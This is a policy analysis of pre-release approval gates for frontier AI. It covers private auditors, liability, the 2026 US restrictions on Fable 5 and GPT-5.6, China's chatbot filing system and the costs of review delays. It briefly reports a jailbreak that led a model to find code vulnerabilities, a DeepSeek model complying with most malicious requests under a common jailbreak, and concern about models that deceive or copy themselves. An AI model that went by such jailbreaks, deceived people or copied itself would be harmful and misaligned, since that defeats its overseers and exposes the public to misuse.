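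Ball favors a related system of private auditors. He argues that they could pay experts far more than government agencies can, buy computing power quickly and invent new methods, such as continuous audits carried out with AI. One organization might specialize in cyberattacks and another in biology. Ball also thinks foreign governments would trust private auditors more than an American agency whose policies change with each administration.

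This could ease the shortage of government experts, but the auditors' customers would be the companies they judge. In the worked example, a developer that can pay only 10 in damages would gain 1.7 by finding an auditor that approved everything, while society would lose about 41. Assigning auditors at random, as Anthropic's framework suggests for evaluators, would stop developers from choosing lenient ones. The government would still need its own experts to check the auditors' work. Waiting for accidents before revoking a license would be unwise if one accident could be catastrophic.

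Ball also acknowledges the criticism that auditors would at first only check whether each developer followed its own safety framework. He replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard, and that the leading developers are best placed to write a good one. He expects the auditors to learn enough over a few years to help develop common standards. In the meantime, a developer with a weak framework could pass its audit.

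### Should approval protect a developer from lawsuits?

A certificate is more attractive if it comes with legal protection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers who choose to be certified should not be liable in tort when customers misuse their models. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that even conditional protection like this would give companies less reason to do more than the rules require, and could freeze safety practices while the field is still young.

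The table compares society's expected payoffs under each option for two developers in the worked example. Both developers know about the second test, but the regulator requires only one test.

| Rule | Developer that can pay 10 | Developer that can pay 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | −40, with no test | 7.5, with two tests |
| Approval that blocks lawsuits | 0.8, with one test | 0.8, with one test |
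| Approval, with lawsuits still allowed | 0.8, with one test | 7.5, with two tests |

The gate stops the poorer developer from releasing an untested model, and liability gives the richer one a reason to do more than the regulator asked. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) similarly concludes, in more general terms, that it is usually best to use both, because regulators don't know enough about each company's risks and companies may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay.

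The combination also solves part of the problem that worries Ramakrishnan, because a developer that is legally required to test for certain dangers can't protect itself in court by choosing not to look. He suggests that legislatures could go further and make directors personally liable for some catastrophes if their company had not hired independent investigators. Under a combined system, however, a developer could spend heavily to satisfy the regulator and then lose in court over the same decision. Courts could reduce this risk by treating approval as evidence, but not conclusive proof, of reasonable care.

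In American law, regulatory approval blocks some injury lawsuits but not others. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the FDA's full approval of a medical device blocked a patient's state-law claims that the device was unsafe. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician keep the damages she had won after losing an arm to an injected drug, although the FDA had approved the drug's label. The law on devices expressly overrides conflicting state requirements, and the law on drugs had no equivalent clause. Congress would need to state explicitly in any AI approval law whether approval blocks such claims, or developers and victims could spend years litigating the question.

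## What have reviews before release shown in the United States and China?

Neither the United States nor China has quite the system that supporters of approval gates want. No American law makes developers wait for approval, but in the summer of 2026 the US government forced one frontier model off the market and delayed another. China has required a security assessment before the public release of generative AI services since August 2023, but the assessment mostly concerns what a chatbot may tell the public.

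### The June order

The Trump administration opposed most regulation of AI until Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By May the administration had drafted an executive order, and several companies planned to send executives to a signing event on May 21. According to PBS, Trump canceled the event because he disliked the text, and told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The draft reportedly gave the government up to 90 days to examine a model. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found that the final version cut this to 30 days but changed little else.

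Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order required officials to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability within 60 days, and let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also required officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.

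Those 30 days come before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", whom it selects with the government. So the whole process could take longer than 30 days if a stage of limited access followed.

Under section 3(c), the order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government had no veto and that developers kept control of their release dates. The law firm King & Spalding noted that the White House also denied on social media that it was overseeing models, saying that such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

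*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reads section 3(c) of the order as a rejection of the "FDA for AI" that people in Washington had been discussing for weeks. But it adds that the order starts building a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a mandatory system would need.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

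Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later, the US government directed it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The directive covered foreign nationals living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

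Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. The reasons for the letter are much less certain. Anthropic said it cited national security but gave no details. The company understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the technique had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the warning had apparently come from Amazon.

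Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the evidence weak. The government did not publish its own account in response, so outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had overreacted or knew something Anthropic did not.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, this is a strained way to regulate a chatbot, partly because the answers a user might get don't exist yet. The government could instead have listed the model itself as a controlled item, but Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

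Anthropic negotiated with the White House while complying with the directive. In a June 30 notice reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), it announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls. It began restoring access the next day. Fable returned with stricter safeguards and passed more requests to weaker models, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

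Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 while Fable was offline, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration was still working out how to test new models. Altman reportedly told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the roughly 20 companies that took part. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which companies were participating. The difference matters because a company that only shares a list can still ignore an objection to it. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model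 publicly on July 9.

OpenAI called its arrangement voluntary, and no public order required it. But the request came less than two weeks after the Fable directive, so OpenAI knew what the government might do to a company that displeased it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, presents it as certain that OpenAI took note. That is likely, though OpenAI could also have thought a short delay was sensible.

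| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by the company or an official | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled the model for everyone | OpenAI limited the release at the government's request |
| Reported, or known only from one side | The government acted on a narrow jailbreak, apparently after a warning from Amazon | Officials approved the first customers and later cleared the public launch |
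| Not public | The government's evidence, and the standard it applied | What officials tested, and what persuaded them to agree |
| Time from restriction to public access | 19 days | 13 days |

The government recalled Fable after release, which suddenly cut off people who already relied on it. The handling of GPT-5.6 was closer to an approval gate, because the public waited for something it had never had. This difference is a modest point in favor of deciding before release, but it doesn't show whether either decision was right. Officials published no findings, so neither case shows that government testers can catch a danger that the developer missed.

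### The unpublished framework

A week before the administration finished its voluntary framework, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed as open questions the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the system was really voluntary. Officials went over the finished framework with company staff on August 4. They did not plan to publish it, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026), although the June order classified only the benchmark and the threshold.

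The public therefore knows the terms only from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gives the fullest account:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk, but reportedly defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk".
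- A developer can voluntarily submit a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close as possible to the one it plans to launch.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.
- The model stays in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed records of who uses it and limits on access by the developer's own employees.

The last term, a limit on employees, could be important because it would also restrict internal deployment, at least for a month. The June order covered only what developers share with the government and its partners. The limit would still apply only to developers that chose to take part.

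Three people familiar with the policy told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) that open-weight models are exempt (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). This leaves out the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. It also leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, although a voluntary American program could hardly have reached them. The exemption may not help American open-weight developers either, since Nolan reports a fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

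*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right called on the government to publish the framework. It was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed things outsiders didn't know, including whether the framework stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. The answer matters to bodies like the UK AI Security Institute, which depend on developers for early access.

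In September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord that the president called "morally binding". On October 4 he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its leaders warned companies against "delayed notification" of incidents and planned a system for reporting them. They also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, but the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. So far, it has added pressure to report incidents but has not publicly replaced the August framework or created a legal gate.

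### An approval system without rules

When Trump signed the June order, Dean Ball argued that it would create an involuntary approval system. In *What Should Be Done*, written after the restrictions on both models, he said that events had proved him right. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. He doubted that officials could write a good standard soon, because few of them had experience with frontier AI. CAISI was in no position to help, because senior officials had fired its new director within days and its staff had reportedly spent much of the spring under an order to stop work.

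Ball wrongly predicted that the government would refuse every request for a general release until it had a standard. Within about two weeks, it had let Fable return to the market and GPT-5.6 enter it, without publishing a standard. But the quick approvals strengthened his main complaint. If officials can refuse a release in June and allow one in July without explaining either decision, the next developer learns very little from the precedent.

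The Cato Institute makes the same criticism and adds that companies have no clear way to appeal. It opposes drug-style approval for AI, but thinks a formal licensing system would in some ways be better than this one. The FDA at least has to work within powers that Congress defined and make technical decisions about specific risks. Cato also argues that companies that refuse the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation.

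The Fable case is weak evidence for that claim, because Anthropic hadn't refused testing. Anthropic said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. If so, the case is more discouraging for developers, because cooperating with the tests did not protect Anthropic from a ban three days after release. A developer would reasonably want approval to mean that officials can't withdraw the product without new evidence.

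### Could officials use a veto against their enemies?

Anthropic and the administration were fighting before June. The Defense Department had been trying since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk," and the dispute had reached the federal courts. Transformer wrote that it was hard to tell whether the government restricted Fable out of concern for safety or to hurt a company it disliked.

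Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the order against Anthropic was fair or vindictive, and the comparison with OpenAI doesn't settle it. OpenAI got a polite request and Anthropic got an order, which looks like favoritism. But Fable was already on sale, so a request to delay it would have been useless, and officials also restricted OpenAI, which had no such public fight with them. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that is very critical of Trump, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

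The Center for American Progress describes several possible abuses. Before an election, the president could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner with early access to a new model and leave out the Democrats. He could delay one company's model while approving a rival's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. Officials could also secretly make politically acceptable answers a condition of a model's release. These abuses are hypothetical, but nothing in the public record of the framework would prevent or reveal them.

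The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that any regulatory choke point, however good its designers' intentions, will become a political tool for a later administration. Drug approval provides some support. In December 2011 the FDA was ready to allow sales of an emergency contraceptive without a prescription to buyers of any age, but the health secretary overruled it. In April 2013 a federal judge called that decision politically motivated and ordered the agency to lift the restriction. The court corrected the abuse, but this took 16 months, and a frontier model delayed that long would be obsolete.

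### Would a statute have helped?

Opponents of gates can cite the summer of 2026 as evidence of how officials use a veto, while supporters can attribute the officials' actions to the lack of a law restraining them. Anthropic took the supporters' view on the day of the directive, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

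Congress had never created an approval gate for AI, but the government stopped a model anyway, which weakens the opponents' argument. Just Security, a website on national security law, had argued in its analysis of the June order that courts would immediately block a mandatory permit system with no statute behind it. The administration avoided that test by using an existing export law against one company and making a request to the other. No court ruled on either action before it was over. Developers can therefore face a veto even if Congress never passes a gate, at least under a government willing to stretch its other powers.

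Congress could have let officials suspend a model for seven days on written grounds, with the suspension lapsing unless a judge extended it. Anthropic would then have had a hearing by June 19, where the judge could have asked whether the jailbroken Fable did anything that GPT-5.5 could not. If Anthropic was right, Fable would have returned 12 days earlier. If it was wrong, there would be a record of the danger, which other developers could have used to check their own models.

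But a statute helps only if officials can't bypass it. An administration that lost in court under the new law could immediately turn to export controls. The Center for American Progress would require disclosure and access to the courts for any restriction on an AI model, whichever power the government used. It would also consider letting Congress override a restriction. This approach seems more realistic than asking Congress to end emergency powers over exports, which the government may need for other reasons.

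Congress would also have to choose who decides. Nolan quotes Representative Lori Trahan, who wants oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A bipartisan commission would be harder for one president to control than a group of White House officials, though the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect commissioners from dismissal. Keeping some evidence secret need not prevent the developer from getting a hearing, because judges already read classified evidence in private.

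None of this would stop a determined government from using delay as a punishment. An agency can keep asking for one more test without ever refusing approval. A short deadline would limit that, but unsafe models could again go on sale because officials were too busy to review them. A better compromise might be to let the developer go to court once the deadline passes, and make the agency show the judge what it still needs and why.

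### Free speech

The White House suggested that overseeing models would threaten free speech, and the First Amendment could limit an approval law. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, in which people need the government's permission before they may speak or publish.

Computer code can count as speech. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that export licensing of encryption software violated the First Amendment, because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the ruling to hear the case again, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The claim to protection is weaker for model weights, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument, and developers sell them, or access to them, for what they do. Courts would probably give more protection to a paper explaining how to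 train a model, and to what people write with a model's help, than to the weights themselves.

How a court classifies the model could determine what kind of gate is lawful. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films before they were shown. It held that a censor must carry the burden of proof, that any restraint before a court's decision must be brief, and that the court must decide promptly. If judges applied these rules to AI, the government would have to prove a model dangerous, whereas Hinton and other supporters want developers to carry the burden of proof. If judges treated the model mainly as a working product, the law would face an easier test and the developer could carry that burden.

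An approval law would be hardest to challenge if it let officials consider only a model's ability to do specific physical or digital harm, such as helping to design a pathogen or breaking into computers. A law that let them refuse a model for "misinformation" or political bias would be much easier to challenge, and should be. The Trump administration has already issued an order against "woke AI", so the law needs to state this limit explicitly.

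The First Amendment also limits informal pressure. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies to suppress views the officials dislike. But a developer would have to prove the coercion. That is hard when the only evidence is a phone call and the developer has publicly called its cooperation voluntary, so informal pressure is harder to challenge than a written refusal.

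Approval gates in the United States also face a legal problem, because no statute authorizes them. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. An agency that tried to base an approval system for frontier AI on an old law would probably lose in court.

### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion, which in practice includes almost any chatbot, must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The rules call this a filing rather than a license, but it works as an approval gate because officials test the service themselves and can send the application back, and the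 company can't lawfully open the service to the public until the filing succeeds.

The company first assesses the model itself, or hires someone to do it, and submits the results to the provincial office of the CAC. Provincial officials review the file and try the model, and the national office makes the final decision. A technical standard from February 2024 sets out what the company must show, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025.

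The 2024 standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the political system, damaging the country's image or undermining national unity, along with terrorism, violence and pornography. The other four cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

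Companies have to check both the training data and the finished service:

| What the company checks | Requirement in the 2024 standard |
|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Do not use it if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful |
| Answers to at least 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| At least 300 questions that the model should refuse | At least 95% refused |
| At least 300 questions that the model should answer | No more than 5% refused |

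The last requirement stops a developer from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. Some of the questions the model should answer are about China's political system, history and culture, so it has to discuss these subjects in a way that officials accept.

Companies know these clear numerical standards in advance, which American developers could not say of their own reviews in June 2026. But the process still isn't entirely predictable. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers what to change, guessed, and passed on the second attempt. The whole process took months. Reviews of that length seem to be common, although the CAC let Baidu and several other companies launch their chatbots within about two weeks of the rules taking effect.

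By the CAC's count, 302 services had completed the national filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. The total rose above 600 in late 2025. Many more products only had to register locally because they used a model that had already passed. The CAC doesn't publish a comparable count of refusals, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate or tell how many companies gave up.

The Chinese system shows that a government can review hundreds of AI products a year before release, but not that it could review that many for catastrophic risks. The Cyberspace Administration of China can handle so many applications because it relies on fixed lists of questions and companies' own assessments. The British and American testing bodies complete far fewer evaluations, partly because they spend weeks trying to find out how much a model can do.

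The pass marks also work better for offensive content than for information about weapons. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions will probably answer one eventually if someone keeps asking. An embarrassing political answer is a nuisance for the government and the company, but a useful answer about how to make a virus contagious could lead to a disaster.

Under the standard, companies should pay attention to such dangers, including models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and the use of AI to write malicious software or make biological and chemical weapons. But it sets no tests for these abilities and no level at which the CAC must refuse a model. The filing requirement also applies only once a company offers a service to the public, so it doesn't cover training, internal deployment or publishing weights without offering a service.

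DeepSeek offers its chatbot openly to the Chinese public, yet a 2025 evaluation by CAISI found that one of the company's models complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak. The American models in the comparison complied with 8%. CAISI is part of the US government, a rival of China's, and it tested downloaded weights without any filters DeepSeek may put around its own service. But this also exposes a weakness in the filing system, because anyone can download the same weights and run them without those filters.

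China's filing system for chatbots shows how easily the same review procedure can serve either safety or censorship. A regulator that can refuse a model for explaining how to make nerve gas needs a list of forbidden answers, a set of test questions and a pass mark, and China's regulator uses all three to keep chatbots in line with the Communist Party. Critics of American approval gates sometimes treat China as a warning that safety review turns into censorship, but it is only a partial precedent, because the Chinese government controlled online speech long before it regulated chatbots and designed the filing system to continue doing so. An American law would have to list the dangers in the statute itself, so that officials could not add political ones later.

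## How much would approval slow development?

Even a fair and lawful gate would slow development. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) objects to approval gates for this reason. Developers would have to run extra tests and wait for officials to decide, and they would never start some projects because approval looked too slow or uncertain.

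Carpenter and Ezell identify the tests as the main cost of drug approval, but the tests are also the benefit to the public. Suppose Juniper's developer would have tested the model for one month, and the regulator requires two. The second month delays release, but that extra testing is the reason for having a gate. Waiting for an official to start the review also delays release, but nobody learns anything about the model in that time. A legislature that wants a faster system should therefore shorten the queue before it cuts the tests.

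Projects that never begin are the hardest to count. Some are no loss because their models would have failed the tests, but others would have been safe and useful. Liability rules can discourage projects too. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

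### How long drug reviews take

*Certified Safe* points out that the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though the agency was approving many more drugs. Much of the improvement followed a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for reviews. *US Food and Drug Administration Approvals, Regulatory Pathways, and Review Time* puts the median at 26.6 months before that law and 10 months after further changes in 2012, while average approvals rose from 23 a year to 47.

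Some of this speed came from faster routes with easier requirements, including surrogate endpoints. The median also leaves out drugs that never won approval and the years of trials before a company files its application. If a typical drug spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, as Amodei says, an 11-month review is about an eighth of the total.

AI tests usually take hours or weeks, so the official decision could make up a much larger share of the wait. The 13-day delay of GPT-5.6 is too short and irregular to show how long approval would take under a permanent system.

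### The drugs that never appeared

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how many new drugs the 1962 law had prevented. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman fitted a formula to the years before the law, using the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. It predicted about 41 new drugs for each year after 1962, so he attributed the whole drop to the law. He then weighed the value of the missing drugs against the money patients no longer wasted on useless ones, and put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on all drug purchases.

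Peltzman's formula rests on only 15 years of data and assumes that new drugs would have been as easy to discover as before. Introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, though the formula accounts for most of that decline. As a check, Peltzman also compared the United States with Britain. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971, a relative fall of 54%. His formula implies a fall of 66% for the later period. Peltzman thinks the British comparison understates the damage, because most of the companies behind Britain's new drugs also sold heavily in America and had to consider American law.

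*Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which is very critical of the agency, cites a 1981 study by Wiggins that also found higher costs and fewer drugs. But a 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive says such estimates met an "exceedingly chilly reception" among policy experts. The essay says there is no obvious way to settle whether the FDA approves drugs too readily or rejects them too readily.

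The 41.5 drugs a year before 1962 had already gone through the safety gate of 1938, although these estimates are often used against approval gates in general. The 1962 law added a requirement to prove effectiveness and removed a 180-day limit on the FDA's decisions. An AI gate that considered only catastrophic harm would be more like the earlier system, because developers wouldn't have to prove that their models were effective. Peltzman's results are a better argument against expanding a gate's purpose, or leaving it without a deadline, than against having a gate.

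### Nuclear power

*Certified Safe* cites nuclear energy as an example of approval stifling an American industry, but concedes that regulation may not be entirely to blame. Electricity generation stagnated, so utilities had less need for new plants of any kind.

The delay caused by licensing a nuclear reactor is hard to separate from delays with other causes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about four years, from 2008 to 2012, to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The second began commercial operation in 2024, years late, after construction problems and the bankruptcy of Westinghouse, which had designed both reactors. Counting all 16 years as regulatory delay would badly overstate the effect of licensing.

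Regulators raised the cost of earlier plants by changing safety requirements during construction, which forced builders to redo finished work. An AI regulator could raise costs in a similar way by adding tests after a developer had trained its model. It would sometimes have to add tests late anyway, because researchers are still discovering what these models can do.

### Why officials may refuse too often

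An official who wants to avoid blame will tend to delay approval, because a dangerous product has identifiable victims and may lead to congressional hearings, while most of the people a delayed product would have helped never find out. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* presents Charles Hooper and David Henderson's argument that the 1962 law was a bigger tragedy than thalidomide itself, because patients died for lack of drugs that companies never developed. This is possible, but nobody can identify those patients, so the claim is hard to verify and the FDA hears little from them.

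Regulators can also face pressure to approve faster when the public knows what it is waiting for. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Almost everyone was waiting for those vaccines, so officials had a strong reason to hurry.

The bias might be weaker for AI than for drugs. Developers can publicize what their unreleased models can do, and about half a year later an open-weight model of similar ability may show the public what it missed. Politicians who fear losing to China will also press for quick approval. But if a delayed model would have helped a laboratory find a treatment six months sooner, the patients who died in those six months are as invisible as the ones Hooper and Henderson have in mind.

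### When is a delay worth its cost?

If delaying a model costs society $2 billion a month, a three-month review costs $6 billion. If officials fear a harm of $600 billion, the review pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that harm by at least one percentage point (6/600). The table shows the reduction needed to break even for other delays and harms, in percentage points.

| Length of review | Harm of $60 billion | Harm of $600 billion | Harm of $6 trillion |
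|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.3 | 0.33 | 0.033 |
| 3 months | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 12 months | 40 | 4 | 0.4 |

These figures are the reductions in risk that a review would have to achieve. If a model has only a 0.5% chance of causing the $600 billion harm, even a perfect three-month review would cost more than it saved. A review that prevents 80% of such disasters breaks even when the initial chance is 1.25%. If the review also wrongly keeps safe models off the market, the initial chance must be higher still for it to break even.

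None of these numbers is known accurately. Older models stay on sale during a review, so each month of delay loses only the extra benefit the new model would have provided, which nobody can measure before people use it. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so a harm of $600 billion corresponds to about 46,000 deaths. A severe pandemic could kill many times that number. The probability of the harm is even less certain, and so is how much a review using today's tests would lower it.

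The calculation is still useful for extreme cases. A month's review is easy to justify if a model might plausibly help start a pandemic, while a year's review for a $60 billion harm would have to lower the risk by an implausible 40 percentage points. The calculation also shows how a bias toward refusal can lead officials to order reviews that cost more than they are worth. An official who expects full blame for the disaster but only a tenth of the blame for lost benefits would treat the $6 billion cost as $600 million, and would therefore order the review for a risk reduction of just 0.1 percentage points.

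### What economists say about slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that might be disastrous. In their numerical example, the initial chance of an eventual disaster is 20%. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the industries using the technology by then can't give it up, and the yearly damage is one to five times what they produce.

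Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the estimated risk. Under the example's formula, the 20% chance falls to about 13% after 10 years and 8% after 20. The best plan is to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and expand gradually to others over about 40 years.

A technology that grows faster should spread even more slowly, over almost 60 years, if its potential damage is large. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and when most of the benefits lie in the future, a short delay at the start sacrifices comparatively little. If the potential damage is small, a faster-growing technology should spread more quickly. Companies left to themselves adopt too early in either case because they bear only part of the harm.

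This supports some restraint, but not simply waiting a few months, because in the same example three months without a disaster lower the 20% chance only to 19.8%. A short delay is worthwhile only if somebody uses it to test the model or strengthen society's defenses. Acemoglu and Lensman also say that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse, and they urge caution about their conclusions.

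Their example assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology. Gans makes the opposite assumption, that people discover harms only through use. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but does damage of 40 in each if it is dangerous, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. If people cannot learn from use, adoption makes sense only if the probability of danger is below 25%. If the first period reveals whether the technology is dangerous and people can then abandon it, full adoption makes sense up to about 39%.

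In Gans's analysis, more care is needed when adoption can't be reversed. With a 20% probability of danger, society should then begin at about 69% of full adoption and expand only if no harm appears. So the case for quick release is stronger for a model its developer can switch off than for one whose weights anyone can copy. But Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, and waiting to see whether harm appears is not an acceptable way to learn whether a model can help cause a pandemic.

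*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both from use and from the passage of time. It recommends that officials cap how far a company may scale up a technology in each period and revise the cap as evidence comes in. This gives the best guaranteed result when officials don't know what the company has learned or how far its interests differ from the public's. Juniper's developer might be allowed a thousand customers at first, then a hundred thousand. It could scale freely below the cap, so this would be less burdensome than applying again at every step, but officials would still need enough information to set a sensible cap.

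*Too fast to adjust* (2026) adds that society's capacity to adjust matters. In its model, gradual adoption is better than instant adoption when the technology's contribution to growth is below a threshold that depends on how well prepared society is.

### Would delay hand the lead to China?

*AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) reports that Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" on September 21, 2026, and named China as the main threat. The argument predates the current proposals. According to the James Madison Institute, Trump had earlier said that a Biden reporting requirement threatened America's lead. In May, the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) argued that requiring officials' approval had held back promising medicines and would also hold back AI.

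The worry that approval would shrink the American lead over China is reasonable. If that lead is about six months, a three-month wait before each release could halve it. Foreign customers might also adopt a Chinese model during the wait and not switch back.

However, a developer can keep working during a review. Suppose each generation of models takes 12 months to produce and each review takes three. If the developer works on the next generation while officials review the previous one, its fifth model comes out three months late. If it can't start until officials decide, each cycle takes 15 months and the fifth model comes out 15 months late. A gate at release can therefore do fairly little damage to a technological lead, as long as the developer can use the model in its own research. Gates before training or internal deployment threaten the lead more, because they can delay the next model.

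Supporters of gates also reply that theft can destroy a lead. *Certified Safe* warns against cutting a review so much that it no longer protects models from theft. The risk of theft is a good reason for security checks but a weak one for long reviews. If a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, a review that shortens the lead by three months must cut the chance of theft by 50 percentage points to break even. An inspection that shortens it by two weeks must cut the chance by only about 8 percentage points.

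*AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* reports a different reply, that China's progress is closely tied to America's. Chinese developers can study American models and train on their answers only after the models are released. If China always followed American releases by six months, a three-month delay would hold back both countries and leave the lead unchanged. If China depended on American releases for only half its progress, the delay would shorten the lead by about six weeks. Nobody knows the true share, and it could fall as Chinese developers improve.

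### Ways to shorten the wait

Early consultation would probably save the most time. Suppose officials and Juniper's developer need three months to plan the tests, two months to run them and one month for the decision. If they start after training, they delay Juniper's release by five months, since the developer's own testing would have taken a month anyway. Planning the tests during training cuts the added delay to two months. If officials also read results as they arrive and decide within a week of the last one, the delay falls to about five weeks. *Certified Safe* also predicts that reviews will get faster as the regulator builds up a collection of reusable tests.

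Deadlines can speed up reviews, but they can also make officials careless. The FDA's present deadlines are goals, so a drug still has to wait if the agency misses one. The Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* reports a median review time of 11.7 months in 2024, close to the agreed timetables despite a rise in missed dates. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data. An AI regulator could publish how often it missed deadlines and why, which would put pressure on managers without forcing reviewers to approve a model they had doubts about.

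Giving reviewers more money would cost little compared with delay. Third Way says that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for it to assess models reliably. If delay costs $2 billion a month, it costs $15 million in less than six hours. Raising the budget to $150 million a year would pay for itself if it shortened one review by just over two days. User fees, which cover slightly more than half of the FDA's budget for medical product safety, could cover the increase.

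Small updates need a faster route to approval. If each of OpenAI's seven versions in ten months had needed a three-month review, the reviews would have added up to 21 months. One full review and six one-week checks would have taken about four and a half months in total. Comparing each version with the last fully reviewed one would help stop developers from splitting a large upgrade into small ones to avoid a full review.
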